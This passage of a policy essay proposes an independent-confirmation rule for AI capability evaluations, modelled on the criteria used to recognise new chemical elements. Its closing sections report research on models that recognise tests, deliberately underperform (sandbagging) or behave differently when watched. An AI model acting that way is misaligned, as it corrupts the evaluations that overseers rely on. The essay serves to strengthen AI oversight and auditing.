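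SB 53 provides no comparable procedure. It requires a developer to describe an evaluator's involvement, but not to publish the evaluator's objections. Under the Accord, the auditor reports to an independent committee of the company's board, which must make sure that the company fixes any problems. The committee can overrule the managers, but its members also have a duty to the company whose product they might delay, just as Berkeley's own governing body would have had a duty to Berkeley if it had ruled on the lab's claim to element 118.

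The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing a model, so unresolved doubts about a developer's evidence could keep its model off the market, much as doubts about decay chains kept elements 112 and 114 unrecognised for years. Under the EU Code, a developer can release a model while such doubts remain, unless the AI Office intervenes.

Embedded evaluators would create further disputes, for example over whether they may examine an internal model that the original agreement did not cover. In its November notice, the AI Office asked experts how to resolve such disputes, who should grade the evaluators, and on what grounds a company might redact their findings.

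## Whether a confirmation rule would work for AI

No law or voluntary promise in force in December 2026 requires a developer to wait for an outsider to confirm that its model is below a danger threshold. The element criteria suggest how such a rule could work. Nobody seems to have published a proposal to adapt them to AI, so the rule below is new and untried, although several of its parts resemble recent proposals for auditing AI companies.

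### A rule modelled on the element criteria

1. A developer that finds a model above a threshold applies the stronger safeguards at once, without waiting for confirmation.
2. A developer's finding that a model is below a threshold is provisional. It becomes final when a second team, which the developer did not choose, reaches the same conclusion by a different method and with at least as much effort at elicitation.
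3. While the finding is provisional, the developer may release the model only with the safeguards that the model would need if the finding were wrong.
4. A neutral panel may waive confirmation if a second test would be an unreasonable burden and the existing evidence leaves no reasonable doubt. The evidence must include several kinds of test that agree, complete logs, and proof that the same tests detect the ability in a model that has it.
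5. The panel may not waive confirmation if the method has no track record, or if another team has tried to confirm the finding and failed.
6. A final result lapses after a fixed period, or sooner if the developer changes the model or its tools in a way that could make it more capable. The panel publishes its reasons for every ruling.

The TWG's waiver and the JWG's insistence on reproduction for untried methods apply to AI evaluations almost unchanged. The provisions about safeguards are additions, because an unconfirmed element poses no danger that would require them.

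Such a rule would give AI developers a reason to want confirmation, since it could let them drop costly safeguards, just as a laboratory that claims a new element wants confirmation so that it gets credit. The rule would also remove the advantage of testing half-heartedly, because a developer that found nothing would have to keep its safeguards on until a more determined team had also found nothing.

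AI companies currently promise much less than a confirmation rule would require. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest score, 50%, on whether outsiders would replicate the company's capability evaluations, and five companies scored zero. All twelve scored zero on a commitment not to interfere with outsiders' findings. These scores cover written promises, so a company's actual practice may be better or worse.

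### What AI auditors propose

The most detailed plan for outside checks comes from Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and co-authors at dozens of organisations. Brundage also co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which launched publicly in January 2026. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) described its purpose as stopping AI companies from grading their own homework. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes it as a think tank that studies how to make outside auditing effective and universal.

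*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of audit. It gives loose estimates of their costs, and its dates for the two highest levels were based on the assumption that heavy investment would soon follow.

| Level | Length | How auditors check test results | Rough cost | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Run their own tests, but rely heavily on the company's statements | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
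| 2, moderate | Months | Repeat a sample of the company's evaluations and look for deliberate underperformance | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years | Examine any system or record and monitor continuously | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Use several teams "with no shared dependencies" and search for deception | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

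They recommend level 1 for all frontier AI, meaning models within about a year of the best, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They count METR's review of Anthropic's first sabotage report among the earliest level 1 audits.

At level 2, auditors would repeat a sample of the company's evaluations. This helps guard against invented or selectively reported results, but it would also repeat any fault in the tests. Brundage and colleagues require fully independent teams only at level 4, which they considered infeasible when they wrote.

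A rule modelled on the one for new elements would require independent confirmation of a single finding, which is much less work than auditing a whole company. AISI's test of OpenAI's Astra models showed that this is already practical for some abilities.

Brundage and colleagues would probably object that a single finding is too narrow. They warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about the part examined but wrong about the company as a whole. For example, a developer may have a riskier internal version of the same model, or may give the public version a new tool after the test. This is a good reason to audit companies as well, but confirming individual results is no less useful, because an audit of a company's decisions depends on whether the test results behind them are right.

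### Replacing the known descendant

A known descendant gives physicists a reference point that other experiments have already established. The nearest equivalent in AI is a reference model whose abilities outsiders have already measured. Before reporting that a new model lacks an ability, a team would run the same test on a reference model known to have that ability. If the reference model also fails, the test is too weak to show that the new model lacks the ability. Berkeley did something similar when it checked its separator on nobelium-252 before searching for element 112.

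On AISI's hardest simulated network, for example, the control was an older model that failed to break in, so its result could not show whether the test might miss a capable model. Astra has broken in repeatedly and could now serve as the control. A laboratory that wanted to clear a new model on the same network would first have to get Astra to break in.

Reference models have weaknesses that known descendants lack. A nucleus of rutherfordium-261 behaves like every other nucleus of its kind in the same state, whereas a new AI model may need different prompts or tools from the reference model to show what it can do. Developers also retire old models, so a panel would need them to keep reference models running for testers. Outsiders must also have established the reference model's score, or one mistaken result could support a series of others.

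A decay chain provided redundancy because it involved several measurements that were unlikely to go wrong together. A developer could provide similar redundancy by combining a question set, a practical task and open-ended attempts by experts. Ten similar question sets would add much less, because they could all fail to test the same practical skill.

In ordinary benchmarks, hidden test items prevent models from inflating their scores by memorising answers. Here a low score is the reassuring result, and memorisation would make that result safer, if anything. Hidden items instead guard against training that teaches a model to refuse or fail the known questions while leaving the underlying ability intact. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to keep or train on outsiders' test material. They also suggest adding canary data, distinctive material that can later reveal whether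 a model has trained on the test.

Complete logs would let the panel see why a model failed. If a technical fault spoiled 5% of the runs, a random sample of 60 logs would include at least one spoiled run about 95% of the time. But the developer produces the logs, and Berkeley's claim to have found element 118 showed that someone can edit a log. Brundage and colleagues propose logs that reveal any tampering, but only at the highest level of their scheme. Until developers can provide such logs, a panel would do well to choose some runs at random and have outsiders repeat them.

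### Confirming that an ability is absent

Discovering an element means showing that something exists, while a safety claim often depends on showing that a model lacks an ability. A weak second experiment therefore has opposite effects in the two fields. Berkeley's short search for Dubna's copernicium left the claim unconfirmed, but an outside team that tests a model too briefly will seem to confirm that it is harmless. If the rule set no standard for the second test, the least competent evaluators would confirm the most safety claims.

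The reference model is one protection against this, and confirming a narrower claim is another. Brundage and colleagues write that a level 1 auditor might conclude, for example, that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that a system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. They add that such an audit can't detect abilities that only sophisticated elicitation would reveal. A second team can confirm a statement limited to a stated budget, set of tools and number of attempts.

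Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, call this "right-scaling" a claim. They want authors to state which version of the model they tested, under what conditions, and what uncertainty remains. Someone must still judge whether real attackers will stay within the limits of the test. The panel could at least make that judgement openly, knowing what those limits are.

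### An illustration of shared errors

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that a model has a dangerous ability and that each of two tests misses it 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, both tests miss it

0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

or 4% of the time.

Now suppose that half of each test's misses come from a shared cause, such as a faulty tool that both teams use. The shared cause operates 10% of the time, and then both tests miss. In the remaining 90% of cases, each test must miss often enough to bring its total to 20%, so its miss rate in those cases is 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 11.1%. Both tests therefore miss the ability

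0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111² ≈ 0.111

or about 11% of the time, nearly three times as often as the independent tests.

A third test with the same weakness would hardly help. All three would miss the ability about 10.1% of the time, compared with 0.8% for three independent tests. The joint miss rate would never fall below 10%, however many such tests the panel added. A second test that missed the ability 30% of the time, but for unrelated reasons, would lower the joint miss rate to 6%. The panel should prefer it to a more accurate test that has the same weakness as the developer's.

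A shared cause of error also makes two clean results less reassuring. If the panel initially put the chance that the model had the ability at 30%, and neither test ever gave a false alarm, one clean result would reduce that chance to 7.9%. A second would reduce it to 1.7% if the tests' errors were independent, but only to 4.5% if they had the shared cause.

Nobody appears to have measured how much real evaluations have in common. Two teams may use the same public benchmark or the same software, or follow the developer's advice on how to run the model. The TWG's warning about repeating "the same unsuspected error" therefore applies more strongly to AI, where teams can easily copy each other's tests.

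### Acting before confirmation

A mistaken element claim gives credit to the wrong people, which the unions can correct later, but a mistaken reassurance about an AI model could lead to an attack before anyone notices the error. It would be wrong to wait for independent confirmation of both alarming and reassuring results, as the unions do with element claims.

For alarming results, the best course is to act first and confirm afterwards, as OpenAI did when it tightened security around Astra. False alarms also do harm, as Anthropic's overcautious biology filters showed. But confirmation can shorten a false alarm, because the developer has grounds to relax the safeguards if a second team finds the model weaker than feared.

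When results are reassuring, a provisional label avoids a long delay before release. Chemists use such labels for new elements. When the unions recognised elements 114 and 116, Spectroscopy reported, they were still called ununquadium and ununhexium, names that spell out the atomic numbers. For an AI model, a label in a system card would not be enough, because users and attackers can ignore it. The developer would also have to keep safeguards on until the results were confirmed. Anthropic made this kind of decision in its precautionary release of Claude Opus 4.

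The reply is weaker where safeguards are unreliable. If people can easily get around a model's filters, a provisional release exposes the public to whatever the test missed. The reply fails altogether when a developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then run the model without the filters and the developer can't recall it. For those releases, and for abilities that could cause the worst harm, developers would need confirmation or a waiver before release.

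### Models that are replaced within months

Physicists could make copernicium-277 again years after GSI first made it and get the same nucleus. But an AI model may no longer be available by the time a level 2 audit or a laboratory trial is finished.

The provisional label covers the first weeks, when confirmation would otherwise come too late to matter. A panel could also save time by concentrating on validating the test. Once outsiders had shown that a test reliably detected an ability in several reference models, they could run it on each new model much faster than they could design a new test. They would still have to adjust the elicitation and check that the test was hard enough for the new model.

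Developers will want to argue that a new model resembles an old one. The panel could accept this argument, but only if outsiders had confirmed the old model's result. This would prevent developers from using one model exempted from testing to exempt the next, which the EU Code appears to allow. Each new model would be compared with the last confirmed one, so the differences would add up until they were large enough to require a new test.

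Brundage and colleagues want certificates to list the conditions they depend on, such as the model version and its safety settings, and to lapse when those conditions change. They acknowledge that there is no agreement on how large a change should make a certificate lapse. A fixed expiry date would be crude but easy to enforce. Late confirmation would still have some value, because if a second team found an ability that the developer's test had missed, it would expose a weakness in a test the developer was probably also using on the next model.

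### Secret models and hazardous questions

A physics laboratory can publish the beam and target it used without handing over its accelerator, but an AI developer that lends out an unreleased model risks theft of the weights. An evaluator that shares a private test risks its questions ending up in the next model's training data. If the test covers biology, the questions and answers might also help an attacker.

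Secure access is the natural answer. Evaluators can work at the company on monitored computers, as teams already do when one company examines another's confidential records before a merger. A more ambitious method uses secure enclaves, protected areas of a processor that can hide the model and the test questions from people who should not see them. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and AISI have tried this, but only on small systems not in commercial use. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) records that more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss how to produce evidence about AI systems, including in confidential evaluations.

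To handle evidence that must stay secret, Vishwarupe and colleagues propose sorting safety claims in papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, by who can check them. Authors would publish the evidence if they safely could. Otherwise they would show it to a confidential panel of five to seven people, drawn from unaffiliated academics and government AI institutes. If that was also too risky, they could still describe the result but could not use it to argue that a model was below a threshold.

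This is a sound principle for the model rule because it allows secrecy without treating unseen evidence as checked. Its weakness is that no conference reviews system cards, but a regulator could require the same treatment for them.

Developers will also want to remove sensitive details from what evaluators publish. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a form of embedded evaluation in September 2026, in which evaluators would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. The evaluators could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

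Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, replied that a company that reserves this right has "already lost the game in terms of safety". That is too strong, since some details would help attackers, but the company should not be the only judge of what to remove. A panel that had read the full report could tell the public whether the removed passages affected the conclusion. If a company refused access without a good reason, the panel could draw an unfavourable inference, as financial auditors do.

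### Finding enough evaluators

At its pace of about one major model every five weeks in the second half of 2026, Anthropic would need about ten confirmations a year. If each cost as much as a level 1 audit, the total would be $3 million to $6 million, which a leading AI company could afford. Finding enough people is harder, because at six weeks per model, Anthropic alone would keep more than one team busy all year.

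Each team also needs a wide range of skills. Chiodo argues that auditors need an expert for every role on the development team, because they can't audit a role's work without one. Many people with the right experience own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar a lead auditor from holding shares in the company under audit, but would let other auditors hold them if they disclosed it.

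A panel could save its evaluators for results close to a threshold and waive confirmation when strong and varied evidence showed that a model was far below one. Like the TWG, it should not waive confirmation just because confirmation is difficult. If nobody was available to test a model near the threshold, the result would remain provisional.

Somebody would have to appoint the panel and pay the second team. Brundage and colleagues note that other industries have repeatedly had trouble when companies chose their own auditors, and they want progress towards different payment arrangements by the end of 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators. Such a body could assign a second team to each claim and pay it from a fund that all developers contribute to. It would need protection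 from the developers' influence, because they would supply the money and much of the expertise.

Embedded evaluators may also grow too close to the staff. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that Amodei's plan was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo shared this worry but insisted that auditors need access to staff more than to documents. The rule could address both points by letting resident evaluators collect the evidence and an outside panel make the ruling.

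### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a nucleus, an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested, and many models are good at spotting a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell test transcripts from real use, drawing on a collection of 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. Each model's score was roughly the probability that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored between 76% and 89%, compared with 50% for guessing, and the newest model from each of the three leading companies did better than that company's older ones. Because the question prompted the models to look for signs of a test, the scores measure how well they can spot one when asked, not how often they think about it unprompted.

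A model that recognizes a test can distort its capability result in either direction. It might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, or use its knowledge of the test to cheat. Sandbagging is the greater danger for a reassuring result, because it would keep the joint miss rate high by causing separate evaluations to miss the same capability.

The evidence is mixed on how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. Other work it cites found that recognising a test and acting on it are separate abilities. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims can mislead unless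 they specify which kind of awareness the testers measured.

A model's written reasoning also doesn't reliably show what it has noticed. Researchers at the nonprofit laboratory Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but models were more cautious with people who seemed to work for AI companies. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said such recognition was no longer visible in newer models.

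Chiodo suggests sampling what a model does when it doesn't think anyone is looking. This would help reveal ordinary misbehaviour, but few real users ask a model to attempt the tasks in a dangerous-capability evaluation. Steinhardt adds that sampling real conversations can't anticipate new problems. Another approach is to change the model's internal activity. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved during the test as it did with real users. A second team could try this only if the developer gave it access to the model's internals, and the method might not work on models that weren't trained for the experiment.

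The panel could also accept that some tests end without a verdict. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether a new model was misaligned, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. That case concerned the model's behaviour, not its capabilities, but an evaluator who suspected sandbagging could also decline. The model would then stay provisional, with its safeguards on. If new models keep getting better at recognising tests, most of them could stay provisional, and developers would have to keep the safeguards on for as long as the models were in use.
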